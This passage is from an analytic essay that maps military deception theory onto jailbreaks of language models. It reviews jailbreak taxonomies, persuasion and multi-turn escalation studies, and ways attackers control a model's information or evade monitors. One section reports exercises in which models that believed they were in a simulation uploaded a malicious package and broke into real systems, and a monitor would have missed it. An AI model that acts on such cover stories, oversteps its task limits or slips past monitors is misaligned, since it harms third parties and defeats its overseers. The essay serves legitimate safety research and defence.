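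### An earlier transfer to computer attacks

Two decades earlier, *Two Taxonomies of Deception for Attacks on Information Systems* (Rowe and Rothstein, 2004) took nine types of deception that James Dunnigan and Albert Nofi had proposed for warfare and applied them to computers. Rowe and Rothstein used their own judgement to score each type from 0 to 10 for its usefulness in attacking and defending information systems, and gave concealment two separate scores.

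| Type | Meaning | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment of resources | Hiding forces or files | 2 | 2 |
| Concealment of intentions | Hiding plans | 7 | 10 |
| Camouflage | Hiding by artificial means | 5 | 3 |
| Disinformation | Letting the enemy find false information | 2 | 4 |
| Lies | Telling the enemy something false | 1 | 10 |
| Displays | Making the enemy see what isn't there | 1 | 6 |
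| Ruses | Posing as the enemy's own side | 10 | 1 |
| Demonstrations | Threatening an attack that never comes | 3 | 1 |
| Feints | Attacking in one place to distract from another | 6 | 3 |
| Insight | Outthinking the enemy | 8 | 10 |

Ruses got the top score for attackers because most attacks on computers involved posing as a legitimate user or program. Lies got only 1 because Rowe and Rothstein thought stealth worked better. That made sense for conventional programs, which check a user's password but not their reason for logging in. A false explanation can change a language model's answer, however, so lying has gone from nearly the least useful method on the list to one of the main ones.

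Their second taxonomy comes from case grammar, a linguistic theory that Charles Fillmore proposed in 1968. In this theory, every action has a set of roles, such as who does it, to what, with what, where, when and why. Rowe and Rothstein suggest that a deception falsifies one or more of these roles. The Trojan Horse falsified the purpose of a gift and what came with it. They listed 32 roles, ruled out 11 as irrelevant to computers and scored the remaining 21. For attackers, the frequency of an action scored 10, because flooding a system with tasks can disable it, while the purpose of an action scored only 3.

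They ruled out two roles, the order of commands and the manner of giving them, because they thought neither could deceive a computer. Both matter in jailbreaks. An attacker who splits a task into several requests relies on their order, and one who rewords a request relies on the manner. The scheme is most outdated where the target has changed from a program that executes commands to one that interprets language. The table of jailbreak families could become outdated in the same way if safeguards change as much again.

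The idea of roles is still useful because it is more precise than Bell and Whaley's categories. Rowe objects that "mimicking" covers an attacker who poses as an administrator, a decoy computer that poses as thousands of sites and a system that gives a false reason for an error. These falsify the agent, the object and the cause of an action, respectively. In the espionage campaign, the false roles were the agent (spies posed as testers), the purpose (theft was presented as defence) and the whole (a step in an intrusion was presented as a routine job). One of Rowe's examples of a false whole uses a similar pretext: an attacker asks someone to change a password briefly to "test the system", then uses the opening to gain permanent access.

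Rowe and Rothstein also turned their scores into a rule for defenders deciding whether to deceive a user they suspect. Let *P* be the probability that the user is malicious, *B* the benefit of deceiving a malicious user and *C* the loss from deceiving an honest one. The expected gain is *PB* − (1 − *P*)*C*, which is positive when *P* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). They ranked possible deceptions by multiplying this gain by a score from each of the two taxonomies and a score for how well the deception suits the occasion.

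In their example, a system falsely tells a user that it is down. With *P* = 0.2, *B* = 10 and *C* = 1, the expected gain is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Multiplying this by scores of 10, 8 and 10 gives 960, which is useful only for comparing options. With the same values of *B* and *C*, the lie is worth telling once the chance that the user is malicious exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. This threshold is more widely useful than the score, because any safeguard that inconveniences honest users involves the same trade-off.

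Rowe later provided somewhat better evidence for the attack scores by counting how often each deception came up in 314 articles from the Risks Digest, a newsletter about computer hazards. The sample contained only ten defensive deceptions, so the defence scores relied on other statistics, a literature survey and judgement.

### Taxonomies made for jailbreaks

Researchers who study jailbreaks have built their own taxonomies, usually around the attacker's technique. Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 participants from a master's course to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text, for two hours each. They collected 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial prompts each. They used these conversations and earlier research to sort jailbreaks into seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation,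 goal conflict, and data poisoning. They argue that labelling conversations by type of harm, the more common practice, helps little when each message looks harmless and the harm emerges late.

Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), sort attacks first by the attacker's access, then by technique within each group. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box attackers have access to the model's internals. They warn that their basic units overlap and that many attacks use several at once.

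The military scheme also describes what the target gets wrong, which can separate attacks that look alike. Hong and colleagues put ciphers and requests recast as code in one class, obfuscation and encoding, because both transform the text of the request. But a safeguard can detect that a message is in cipher, whereas it may mistake a request recast as code for ordinary programming. A developer could reasonably flag every message in cipher but not every programming request, so for recast requests it would have to look for the harm in the answer.

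Giarrusso and colleagues put invented stories in the same family of jailbreaks as false claims of academic research. A false claim about research is meant to be believed, but an openly fictional story need not deceive anyone. Bell and Whaley call a false display that fools nobody a "conceit", and give the beards on statues of female pharaohs as an example. Some roleplay jailbreaks may be conceits.

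Elsewhere, the military scheme merges strategies that should stay separate. Posing as a doctor and posing as the developer are both mimicking, but they call for different defences. A model can safely ignore a user who claims the developer's authority, because the developer has its own channel for instructions, but if it ignored everyone who claimed to be a doctor, it would fail real doctors. Giarrusso and colleagues keep this distinction by treating privilege escalation as a separate family. The six categories also don't distinguish attacks by the attacker's access, or by whether they take one message or twenty.

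Some attacks do not fit the scheme. The persuasion family includes insistence, urgency and threats, which may pressure a model without misleading it. Goal-conflict attacks raise the same difficulty. A very long prompt counts as masking if the safeguard overlooks a request buried in the text, but it is not deception if the length merely makes the model malfunction.

Bell and Whaley hold that anything outside their six categories is not a true deception, so by their own standard these gaps don't count against them. This also makes their claim to cover every deception impossible to refute. A better test is whether we can predict which traces an attack leaves from its category, which requires people to agree on which category an attack belongs to.

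### Would two coders agree?

Bell and Whaley's own examples give reason to doubt that their categories are easy to tell apart. They count a dust cloud as masking when the Mongols raise it to hide their movements, and as mimicking when it stands in for an army. They also imagine a general who has one officer stir up dust on the left before another attacks on the right. That sounds like decoying, but they classify it as mimicking.

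Some of the quiz answers in *Cheating* are hard to reconcile. Dayan once had a patrol wear Bedouin sandals so that its footprints would look like those of Arab smugglers. *Cheating* classifies this as mimicking. The American officer Frederick Funston captured the Filipino leader Emilio Aguinaldo with the help of Filipino troops dressed as rebels. *Cheating* classifies this as inventing, although both commanders had dressed their men as somebody else.

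Repackaging and mimicking are especially hard to tell apart. An insect that looks like bark to avoid birds is repackaged, but a mantis that looks like a stick to catch prey is mimicking. The two differ in purpose, which a coder can only guess from a prompt. Suppose a user falsely claims to be a novelist and puts a dangerous question into a scene. One coder might call this repackaging because it disguises a real request, another might call it mimicking because the user imitates a novelist, and a third might call it inventing because the scene is made up.

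*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies Whaley's categories to AI agents that deceive each other. The researchers built a version of *Among Us* inside Minecraft, in which two AI "imposters" try to kill six AI "crewmates" without being found out. Two of the researchers independently read 48 game logs and listed the kinds of deceptive behaviour they saw. One list had 23 kinds and the other 28, and 20 matched one to one. The team merged the lists into 23 behaviours and labelled each with one of Whaley's categories.

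Agreement on the behaviours was good. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 between the two researchers and 0.71 between human labels and those of Qwen3.6-27B, the model that labelled the remaining games. But these figures cover only the 23 behaviours. Each behaviour came with a fixed category, so nobody had to choose between Whaley's six categories while coding. The figures suggest that people can agree on whether an imposter stalked a victim, but they don't measure whether people would agree that stalking is mimicking.

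Ahn and colleagues apply the categories inconsistently. They label stalking as mimicking, but their definitions use it as an example of both mimicking and repackaging. The definitions also put framing another player under decoying, while the list of behaviours puts accusations against innocent players under inventing. They place all eight kinds of outright false statement under inventing, so the category barely distinguishes one lie from another. That would be a serious limitation in sorting jailbreaks, which depend heavily on what the user falsely claims.

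A doctoral student who had not seen the list also divided the behaviours differently, coming up with 16 categories after studying five of the games. Only 8 of the 23 behaviours on the list matched one of these categories exactly. Another 7 fell into broader categories, 4 matched partly and 4 were missing, though the missing ones were rare in the games.

People classifying jailbreaks would probably agree more often if they labelled each safeguard's mistake separately, instead of labelling the attacker's wording. They would also need to allow several labels for one attack, as the espionage campaign requires. Hong and colleagues have released 445,752 jailbreak prompts labelled by tactic. As a trial, two people could independently sort a few hundred of these into Bell and Whaley's six categories. If they agreed only on whether each attack hides or shows, defenders would do better to keep that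 distinction and drop the six categories.

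## Do attacks that fit the target's expectations succeed more often?

After choosing a type of disguise, a deceiver still has to choose a story. Military planners' rule for this, Magruder's principle, is that it is easier to maintain a target's existing belief than to change it. The rule is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched a small garrison around to make it look large to an opponent who already overestimated Confederate numbers. *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, the opening chapter of the US Army's manual on battlefield deception, lists the rule first among ten maxims.

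Officers still invoke the principle. Posey and Zesinger (2025), in *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, illustrate it with an ambush over North Vietnam in 1967. American F-105 fighter-bombers flew predictable missions there, so Colonel Robin Olds had more agile F-4 fighters copy their radio chatter and electronic signature. The North Vietnamese attacked what they took for F-105s and lost seven aircraft without shooting any down.

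Applying the principle to jailbreaks is an inference. The principle would predict that a false account of a request gets past a safeguard more often if the safeguard already rates that account as likely. The prediction fails if unlikely accounts work just as well.

### Why beliefs resist change

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, explained the principle by how intelligence analysts work. Their evidence is vague, and the vaguer the evidence, the more people see what they expect. Analysts also start on a problem early, when it is least clear, and early impressions last. Heuer cites research from 1964 in which people who first saw a blurred image found it harder to recognise once it was clearer.

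After that, the evidence arrives in pieces too small to overturn the current view, so the analyst fits each one into it and seldom weighs them all together. American analysts admitted that they had worked this way before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, comparing each day's reports with those of the day before. Beliefs can even survive attempts to destroy them. British intelligence once tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, hoping to make its other double agents look more reliable. However blatantly the agent behaved, the Germans refused to believe that the agent had changed sides.

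Some of this resistance is reasonable. Suppose a commander thinks a landing at A is four times as likely as a landing at B. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of B against A are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the new evidence would be if the landing were at B than if it were at A. A deceiver needs no evidence to keep the commander expecting A, but needs evidence with a ratio of 16 to make the commander think B is four times as likely as A, because 1/4 × 16 = 4.

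Heuer claims that people change their beliefs even less than this arithmetic requires. Better training might remove this bias in an AI model, but even a model that weighed evidence perfectly would be easier to mislead in the direction it already leaned.

Heuer also argues that a deceiver can make more mistakes when the story agrees with the target's beliefs, because the target explains away leaks and clumsy details. When the story contradicts those beliefs, the same habit of explaining away evidence protects the target, and a small misjudgement by the deceiver may ruin the plan. If this holds for jailbreaks, attacks that use an expected story should still work after rewording more often than attacks that use an unexpected one.

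### Calais and Sicily

By early 1944, Hitler and almost all his senior military advisers expected the Allies to invade France at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Allies knew this because they were reading German ciphers, a source they called Ultra. They therefore designed Fortitude South, the deception that protected the real landing in Normandy, to fit what Hitler already expected. They invented an army group in south-east England, put the famous General Patton in command, and supported the story with radio traffic, dummy landing craft and reports from double agents.

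The deception became hardest to sustain on 6 June 1944, when the landing in Normandy might have exposed it. The deceivers presented the landing as a diversion, with the main attack still to come at Calais. The Germans could accept this without giving up their belief in an attack at Calais, since they only had to reinterpret the landing. They kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

It is harder to establish how much of that was due to the deception. The Allies also pretended to threaten Norway, and when Ultra showed the German garrison staying there, they took it as proof that the pretence was working. According to the US Army, Hitler kept the troops there because he considered Norway his "zone of destiny", and would have done so without any deception. A deception that fits what the target already expects will often look successful whether or not it had any effect.

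Operation Mincemeat, in which the British put false papers on a dead body in 1943, is the best-known attempt to work against a target's expectations. The Allies were about to complete their conquest of Tunisia, and Sicily was the obvious next step. The papers pointed to Greece and Sardinia as the real targets and presented Sicily as the cover target, which gave the Germans a way to explain away any genuine sign of an attack on Sicily. The German high command accepted the papers and sent reinforcements to Greece, including an armoured division from France. The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July.

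Heuer advises anyone who has to change a target's mind to start with strong, obvious evidence that forces the target to take the new idea seriously, and to follow it quickly with supporting evidence. Weak hints sent in advance tend to get lost because the target ignores or misreads what doesn't fit its expectations. Heuer does not discuss Mincemeat here, but it matches the advice well. Its main evidence was a letter between senior officers, and a fictitious army in Egypt supported the same story. The planners also dropped simulated threats to northern and western France and to two small islands, because so many threats would have been hard for the Germans to believe, and because Sicily would have stood out as almost the only place not under threat.

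It is hard to find a deception that changed its target's mind without building on an existing belief. Even Mincemeat built on Hitler's worry about the Balkans, which supplied Germany with oil and metals. The papers strengthened that fear and weakened another he already had.

### Four failures against four

The best statistical evidence for Magruder's principle is in *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a 1981 paper from the CIA's Office of Research and Development that the US Army manual draws on. The CIA's analysts took 131 deceptions from a database derived from Whaley's and judged whether each was "keyed" to the target's preconceptions.

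| | Surprise | No surprise | Share that achieved surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed to preconceptions (110) | 106 | 4 | 96% |
| Not keyed (21) | 17 | 4 | 81% |

The difference looks impressive, but it rests on only eight failures. The usual chi-square test puts the probability of such a large difference arising by chance at about 0.007. That test is unreliable when expected numbers are small, and here chance alone would place only 1.3 failures in the smaller group. Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by counting all the ways of distributing eight failures among 131 cases. The probability that four or more would fall among the 21 is

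P = Σ C(21, *k*) × C(110, 8 − *k*) / C(131, 8), for *k* from 4 to 8,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This comes to 0.023, so chance is still an unlikely explanation, but three times less unlikely than the chi-square test implies.

A larger worry is that hindsight may have influenced which deceptions the analysts classed as keyed. Someone who knows that a deception failed may easily conclude that it required the enemy to believe something improbable. The US Army describes no precaution against this, such as using coders who did not know the outcome. Even a little hindsight could spoil the result, because if the analysts had classed just one of the four failures in the smaller group as keyed, the probability would rise to 0.10.

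The planners also chose their own methods. They based 84% of these deceptions on the enemy's preconceptions, presumably because they believed in the principle too, and may have tried to change the enemy's mind only when they had no alternative. Some of the extra failures among those attempts could therefore be due to the bad situations rather than the method.

On this evidence, fitting the target's expectations is an advantage but not a requirement, so the table doesn't support the strongest version of the principle. Heuer calls deceptions that go against the target's beliefs difficult, yet 17 of the 21 deceptions not keyed to the target's expectations achieved surprise. The true success rates may be lower in both rows, because failed deceptions are probably missing for the same reasons that make Whaley's success rates too high.

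### What does a safeguard expect?

To apply the principle to AI, we need to know which assumptions are built into a safeguard before the attacker offers any story. The most important is probably that nearly all users are harmless. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) presume in *Call Me A Jerk* that most users are good actors, and a public AI system would be unusable if its developer assumed otherwise.

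An invented example shows how strong this starting point is. Suppose one user in a thousand means harm, and a certain question is 50 times as common among harmful users as among the rest. The odds that someone asking it means harm are then 50 to 999, or about 5%, so a safeguard that assumed an innocent explanation would be right about 19 times out of 20. The attacker only has to avoid giving strong evidence against that assumption. Most jailbreaks with a cover story resemble Fortitude South more than Mincemeat, because they rely on what the target already expects.

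Training makes a model more willing to help, so it tends to comply when a request is unclear. This is more a disposition than a belief, and an attack that exploits it may work through pressure rather than deception.

Developers also publish their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both discuss how a model should treat ambiguous requests and claims it can't verify. Attackers can therefore simply read the sort of information that the Allies needed Ultra to learn about Hitler. A model may not behave as its developer intends, but attackers can check by prompting it.

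### Persuasion experiments

The largest relevant experiments concern persuasion. Meincke and colleagues, including the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested Cialdini's seven well-known principles of influence on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. These experiments have precedents in research on people, such as a 1966 study that found nurses were more likely to follow improper medical orders when the caller claimed to be a doctor.

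Researchers asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a common anaesthetic. Each persuasive prompt had a matched control of similar length and tone that left out or weakened the persuasion. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations for every combination of request, persuasion principle and prompt version, 28,000 in all, and had another model judge whether GPT-4o mini complied. It complied in 33.3% of conversations with the control prompts and 72.0% of those with the persuasive prompts.

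Meincke and colleagues now describe that study as preliminary. Its successor, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before they answer (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) in 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Every principle raised it in every model, although two of the 21 increases were not statistically significant.

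The table shows compliance with the control prompts and then with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the prompt adds | GPT-4o mini, lidocaine request (2025) | Three reasoning models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Association with an expert | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | A milder request beforehand | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
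| Reciprocity | A larger favour to the model | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | A suggestion that others do it | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

The controls in the 2025 column all contained the same question about lidocaine, but compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Incidental details of the wording evidently mattered at least as much as the persuasion, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking the principles. In both studies, Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking them this way.

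The average gain fell from 39 percentage points to 16, and Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reports that newer models are harder to sway. The two studies used different models, prompts, requests and scoring, so the fall is only a rough measure of progress. Meincke and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the easy insult request in the earlier study. That request can't explain much, because the gain on the lidocaine request alone was 38 points. The choice of drug may matter more, since the gain dropped to 28 points when they added two other drugs and three other insults to the 2025 study.

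The effect may also be smaller than 16 points for the most dangerous requests. After a pilot for the 2026 study, the team kept only substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained, where persuasion can change the response most. All three models date from the second half of 2025 and belong to their makers' smaller lines, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may respond differently.

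These results support Magruder's principle only indirectly, because the controls were neutral rather than contrary to the models' expectations. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models have learned from human text that praise, expert endorsement and earlier favours often come before agreement, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperation. If so, persuasive prompts work because they fit a tendency the models already have.

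But this kind of persuasion may be pressure rather than deception. Some of the reasoning models even wrote about the flattery in their reasoning ("The user is trying to butter me up"). The authority prompts, which lie about who endorses the request, are closer to a ruse, and they produced one of the smaller gains in the 2026 study.

### Building an expectation

If the target has no useful expectation, a deceiver can create one. In conditioning, the deceiver gets the target used to a pattern in small steps, so that the target stops reacting to it. The standard example is the Channel dash of February 1942, when the German warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* escaped from Brest through the English Channel, within range of British radar.

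A sudden burst of jamming would have warned the British, so General Wolfgang Martini, the head of the Luftwaffe's signals service, had German stations jam the radars at the same time every day beforehand. By most accounts they also raised the strength of the jamming gradually. The British operators blamed the atmosphere for the interference, and by 12 February they were so used to it that the ships got away. The jamming blinded the radars, but it worked as deception because the Germans had given the operators a harmless explanation for it.

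The Royal Air Force did something similar before it bombed Peenemünde, the German rocket research centre, on 17 August 1943. Mosquito bombers had been flying to Berlin along the same route for some time. That night eight of them flew it again and drew 203 German fighters to Berlin, while 597 bombers headed for Peenemünde. The British lost 40 of those bombers and one Mosquito. A postwar German account estimated that they would have lost another 160 bombers without the diversion.

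The corresponding jailbreak moves from harmless requests to harmful ones over several turns. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, attributed its success against eight models of the time to the human wish to stay consistent with earlier behaviour. In the more recent commitment results of Meincke and colleagues, a single milder request beforehand raised compliance from 47% to 83%, the largest gain of the seven. In their published example, however, the control question has no earlier exchange, so some of the gain may come from the model having already answered a chemistry question, whether or not that question was a step towards the forbidden one.

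The comparison with the Channel dash has limits. The radar operators learned to ignore a signal, whereas a model in a long conversation has also written the earlier answers, which may make it more likely to continue in the same way. Martini also needed days or weeks to condition the operators, while an attacker conditions a chat model within one conversation and usually has to start again in the next.

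A classifier that scores each message separately isn't influenced by earlier messages, but it will miss a gradual change across them. One that reads the whole conversation can compare the last request with the first. The analysts Heuer described seldom had time to re-examine all the evidence afresh, but a developer can assign that task to another copy of the model.

### Models that took the internet for a simulation

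In 2026, Anthropic gave several Claude models exercises in which a model must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but internet access was open because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises. The models held on to the false belief and broke into real systems. Nobody intended to mislead them, so these cases are not deception, but they show what happens when a model starts with a wrong expectation and then meets evidence against it.

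In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. In the one that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model generally described its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning. When security scanners examined the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

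Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time and without the run's history. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. That gap overstates the bias because nobody had told the fresh copies that they were in a simulation, and because Anthropic asked them directly but counted only unprompted mentions in the original run.

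In a fairer comparison, Mythos 5 was asked similar questions at many points in the run. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. Within about 180 actions, that share fell to around 15%, and it later fell almost to zero, even though signs that the internet was real kept accumulating. Heuer described a similar pattern in analysts who receive their evidence a little at a time.

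It is less clear that the false belief caused the attack. Anthropic edited the evidence available just before the model committed itself, then reran the model many times from that point. When the evidence included signs of a real system, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of runs whichever way the evidence pointed. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model searched for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs.

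Momentum may explain some of this. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the limits of the task. The model stopped in 90% of the reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. The reminder was the same, and nothing suggests that the model had come to misunderstand it. Escalating jailbreaks may succeed partly because of the same effect, which would make them less like the Channel dash and more like the attacks that work by pressure.

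In another incident, belief about whether the target was real seems to have mattered more. An internal research model tested at length whether its internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of Anthropic's replays of this stage. Later in the original incident, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack, but it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the target was real into the model's reasoning, the model backed off every time. It backed off in 14% of runs after a neutral statement and never after a statement that everything was simulated.

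The mistaken belief could also have misled a safeguard. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. An attacker who gives a model a false belief may therefore deceive a monitor without communicating with it directly.

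These incidents probably show the strongest effect that expectations can have. The belief came from the people running the test, who have more authority than an ordinary user and whose instructions a model has good reason to trust. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

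### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test of Magruder's principle would put the same requests to the same models with expected and unexpected stories. To measure what a model expects, researchers could first list a range of possible askers and purposes for each of several hundred requests and have fresh copies of the model estimate how likely each one is. They would then have settled which stories count as "keyed" to the model's expectations before knowing which attacks succeeded, a precaution the CIA's analysts apparently did not take. The requests should be ones that the model refuses but whose answers would do little damage.

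The test would present each request with a likely story, an unlikely story and no story. The stories would need to be similar in length and tone, and to justify the request equally well if true. Otherwise, the test could not separate the effect of a story's plausibility from the effect of the permission it gives. A claim to be a doctor, for example, may succeed because doctors are entitled to an answer, not because a doctor is likely to be asking. In another version, the prompt could state that the likely story is untrue. The same check would help to classify roleplay.

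Developers train models on known attacks, so a model may learn to treat a story as a sign of an attack because attackers overuse it, even if the story is also common among honest users. This complication has no close military parallel. To account for it, researchers should measure both how likely each story is and how suspicious it looks, and analyse the two separately.

If expected stories succeeded 96% of the time and unexpected ones 81%, as in the CIA's table, a test would need only about 70 independent requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating one request a thousand times would not be a substitute, because the lidocaine results show how much success depends on the exact wording.

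The same experiment could test Heuer's advice about the order of evidence. Anthropic's method of editing the evidence and rerunning the model from a fixed point would suit this test. Strong evidence should work better at the start than at the end when the story is unlikely, but the order should make little difference when the story is likely.

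## What made deceptions succeed, and do attackers of AI have the same advantages?

Military deception succeeded in 91% of the attempts in Whaley's 1969 cases, and 123 of the 131 deceptions in the later CIA data (94%) achieved surprise. Both collections probably miss some failures, but these rates are still surprisingly high, given that a deception can go wrong at every stage between the planner and the enemy commander.

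Daniel and colleagues attribute the high rate partly to the deceiver's low risk. The target is already looking for signs of its enemy's intentions, so it will usually pick up some of the false ones. The deceiver is probably no worse off if the target dismisses them, and a target that merely takes them seriously loses time it could have used better.

Some deceptions still do better than others. To explain why, Daniel and colleagues turned to two newly declassified documents. A deception planner at the Allied headquarters in Europe wrote one in September 1944, and the German general Hans von Greiffenberg wrote the other six years later. The two men largely agreed, and both called for secrecy, central coordination, a plausible story that several sources confirm, and a readiness to adapt. Daniel and colleagues add that success also depends on the target's expectations, which Magruder's principle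 covers, and on who holds the strategic initiative.

Extending these conditions to jailbreaks is an inference. If they matter there too, attackers should do worse when a developer limits what they can see, how often they can try, or how much of the safeguard's input they control.

### Secrecy, and why leaks did little harm

Greiffenberg thought that any deception would fail without the strictest secrecy, and accepted that an army may have to deceive its own troops to maintain it. Both planners also wanted a single high headquarters to direct everything, so that a careless detail would not expose the deception.

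Careless deceivers have succeeded more often than they expected. Dozens of clues to the German attack of June 1941 reached the Soviet Union. Stalin dismissed the warnings as Allied attempts to provoke a quarrel with Germany, so the leaks helped the deception.

A deceiver has two things to hide: the real plan and the fact that a deception is under way. A deception can survive the loss of either secret, because the target may overlook or misread the leak, and a target that suspects a trick must still decide which of several stories is true. Large leaks may even be safer for the deceiver than small ones, because they look too good to be true. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten intelligence windfalls, five genuine and five planted. The targets accepted all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine ones, so they judged only one of the ten correctly. Ten cases can't establish a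 rate, and histories are less likely to record a planted document that nobody believed. But the pattern makes sense, because deceivers take care to make the loss of a document look natural, and genuine losses get no such preparation.

A jailbreaker also has two secrets, the purpose of the request and the method of disguising it. Discovery of the method should hurt a jailbreaker more than it hurts an army, because a developer that obtains a jailbreak can test whether it works, while an intelligence staff that captures a plan has to argue about whether it is genuine.

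The developer still has to act on what it learns. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models and their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a system that an expert broke in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The attack still worked after it became public because the developer had neglected to defend against it, not because it had misread the evidence as Stalin did.

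Coordination matters less to most jailbreakers than it did to Greiffenberg, because one person can manage a whole conversation. But it matters more when an attacker spreads a task over many accounts, because one mistake may reveal that the accounts are connected.

### Plausibility and the control of channels

A lie also has to describe something the deceiver could really do. In the summer of 1943, the Allies pretended they were about to invade France, in a set of deceptions called Cockade, hoping to draw the Luftwaffe into damaging battles and keep German troops in the west. German intelligence judged that Britain lacked the forces for an invasion that summer, and hardly reacted. For Fortitude the next year, the British had 35 to 40 divisions available for a cross-Channel attack and invented enough more to double that number.

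The Allied planner of 1944 insisted that an enemy will react only to information that a second source confirms. A deceiver who controls several information channels can therefore make them confirm each other, and one who controls nearly all of them can also keep out evidence that would expose the lie.

In Britain, the deceivers came close to controlling all of Germany's sources of information. British intelligence had caught the German spies in the country and ran many of them as double agents, under a scheme known as Double-Cross. German air reconnaissance was in decline, and the sea kept out casual observers. The Germans relied heavily on these agents because they had few other sources, and they forgave the agents' glaring mistakes. The German spymasters' pay also depended on how well their agents performed, which gave them a reason not to look too closely. In the Mediterranean, independent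 German agents kept sending home rumours and observations, and the British found deception there harder and less predictable.

The British ran such a system and were also fooled by one. For several years, German military intelligence controlled all the Allied agents in the Netherlands and used their radios to deceive London.

The best cover stories contained few lies. When the Allies prepared to invade North Africa in 1942, they could not hide the build-up at Gibraltar, but they successfully explained it as reinforcement for Malta. Their feigned threats to Norway and northern France, which were less connected to any visible activity, convinced few people. One deception expert estimated that a story should be 80 to 90% true, so that the target can confirm most of it.

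A chat model is in a position like that of German intelligence in Britain. Within one conversation, the attacker writes nearly all the information the model has about the request. The model usually can't call a hospital to check whether a doctor works there, so it has to act on a single source, which the Allied planner thought no enemy would do. Newer models are not always more sceptical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards.

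Attackers have less control outside the conversation. Someone else holds their payment details and the record of their earlier requests, and the model writes the answer that an output classifier checks. A determined attacker can sometimes regain control by shutting a safeguard out of the exchange. AISI warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack when a weaker model monitors it, because the user and the model can communicate in a form that the monitor can't interpret.

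### Feedback, from Ultra to the chat window

A deceiver who can watch the target can adjust the plan when something unexpected happens. In 1941 the rumour that Hitler would send Stalin an ultimatum before attacking seems to have arisen by itself, and the Germans noticed and reinforced it. The planners of Fortitude expected their story to stop working soon after the Normandy landings. When they saw that the Germans still expected a second invasion, they kept the story going for nearly two months.

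The British had two unusually good ways of watching the Germans. They learned what German intelligence was worried about from the questions it sent to its supposed agents. Through Ultra, the reading of German ciphers, they learned how Hitler and his staff were responding to the stories. Ultra was useful only if the decrypts arrived in time, which the historian Ronald Lewin called a "knife-edge business". John Bevan, who directed British strategic deception, gave Ultra full credit for making the more complicated stories sustainable. Feedback from a less private source is riskier, because a target that discovers the channel can use it to send lies back.

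A jailbreaker doesn't need codebreakers to find out whether an attack worked, because the model answers or refuses within seconds. A new conversation also normally begins without any memory of the last attempt. But an ordinary user sees only the final reply. They can't see a classifier's score or whether a reviewer has begun to look at the account, and they may be unable to tell whether a dangerous answer is correct. That doubt about correctness gives little protection once an attack is good enough, since the universal jailbreaks that AISI found drew out answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

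Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an attacker something closer to Ultra. The attacker can read the model's internal activations and rehearse without the developer watching, whereas the planners of Fortitude had no stand-in for Hitler on which to test their deception. An attack that works in rehearsal may then work on other models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview from September 2026, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to frontier systems. This fits the finding of Angell and colleagues that strong jailbreaks often transfer between models with similar internal representations.

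### What adaptive attackers can do

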